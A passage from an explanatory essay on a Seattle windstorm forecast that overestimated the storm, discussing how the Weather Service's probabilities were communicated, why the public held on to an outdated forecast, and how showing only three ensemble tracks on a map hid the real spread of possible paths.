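The Weather Service did publish the change. On Thursday morning its Seattle office gave a 1 in 3 chance that the storm would cross the area directly, bringing a windstorm people would long remember. It gave a 2 in 3 chance that the centre would pass further offshore, bringing the kind of inland winds that occur a couple of times a season. The storm stayed further offshore, and gusts over Seattle mostly reached 30 to 40 miles an hour, compared with a forecast of 40 to 60.

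Mass blames poor communication of the uncertainty, and newspapers and social media that kept reporting a repeat of 1962. He doesn't mention a wish for consistency as a cause. Shoppers emptied the stores, and organisers cancelled events at times when no model showed any danger. One reader commented below his post that amateurs following the models and the radar on Saturday had seen the storm drift west hours before the official announcement. That fits Burgeno's account of a slow update, but a comment is weak evidence, and a delay of hours could have many causes.

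Both accounts may be partly right. The official forecast could have changed on Thursday while the public kept the impression it had formed on Wednesday. Finding out whether forecasters held anything back for the sake of consistency would require interviewing them or reading their messages from that Friday. Without that, the storm is good evidence that people can keep believing an outdated forecast after it has been corrected, but weak evidence about why they do.

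The public also saw only a narrow part of the range. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, published a map of three tracks that the Weather Service's forecasters were looking at on Saturday morning. The real storm passed to the west of all three, and the Seattle office apologised that it had not turned out as predicted. Mass told the site that the ensembles contained dozens of tracks, including some further out.

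Three storm tracks on a map look like the limits of where the storm can go. If they were three random runs from a sound ensemble, the real storm would have a one in four chance of passing west of all three and a one in two chance of passing outside them on either side. Mass puts the error in the track at about 60 miles, which he considers ordinary for a forecast a day ahead. Few of the people who had stocked up for a disaster could have known that such an error was ordinary, because the map showed where the storm might go but not how often storms go elsewhere.
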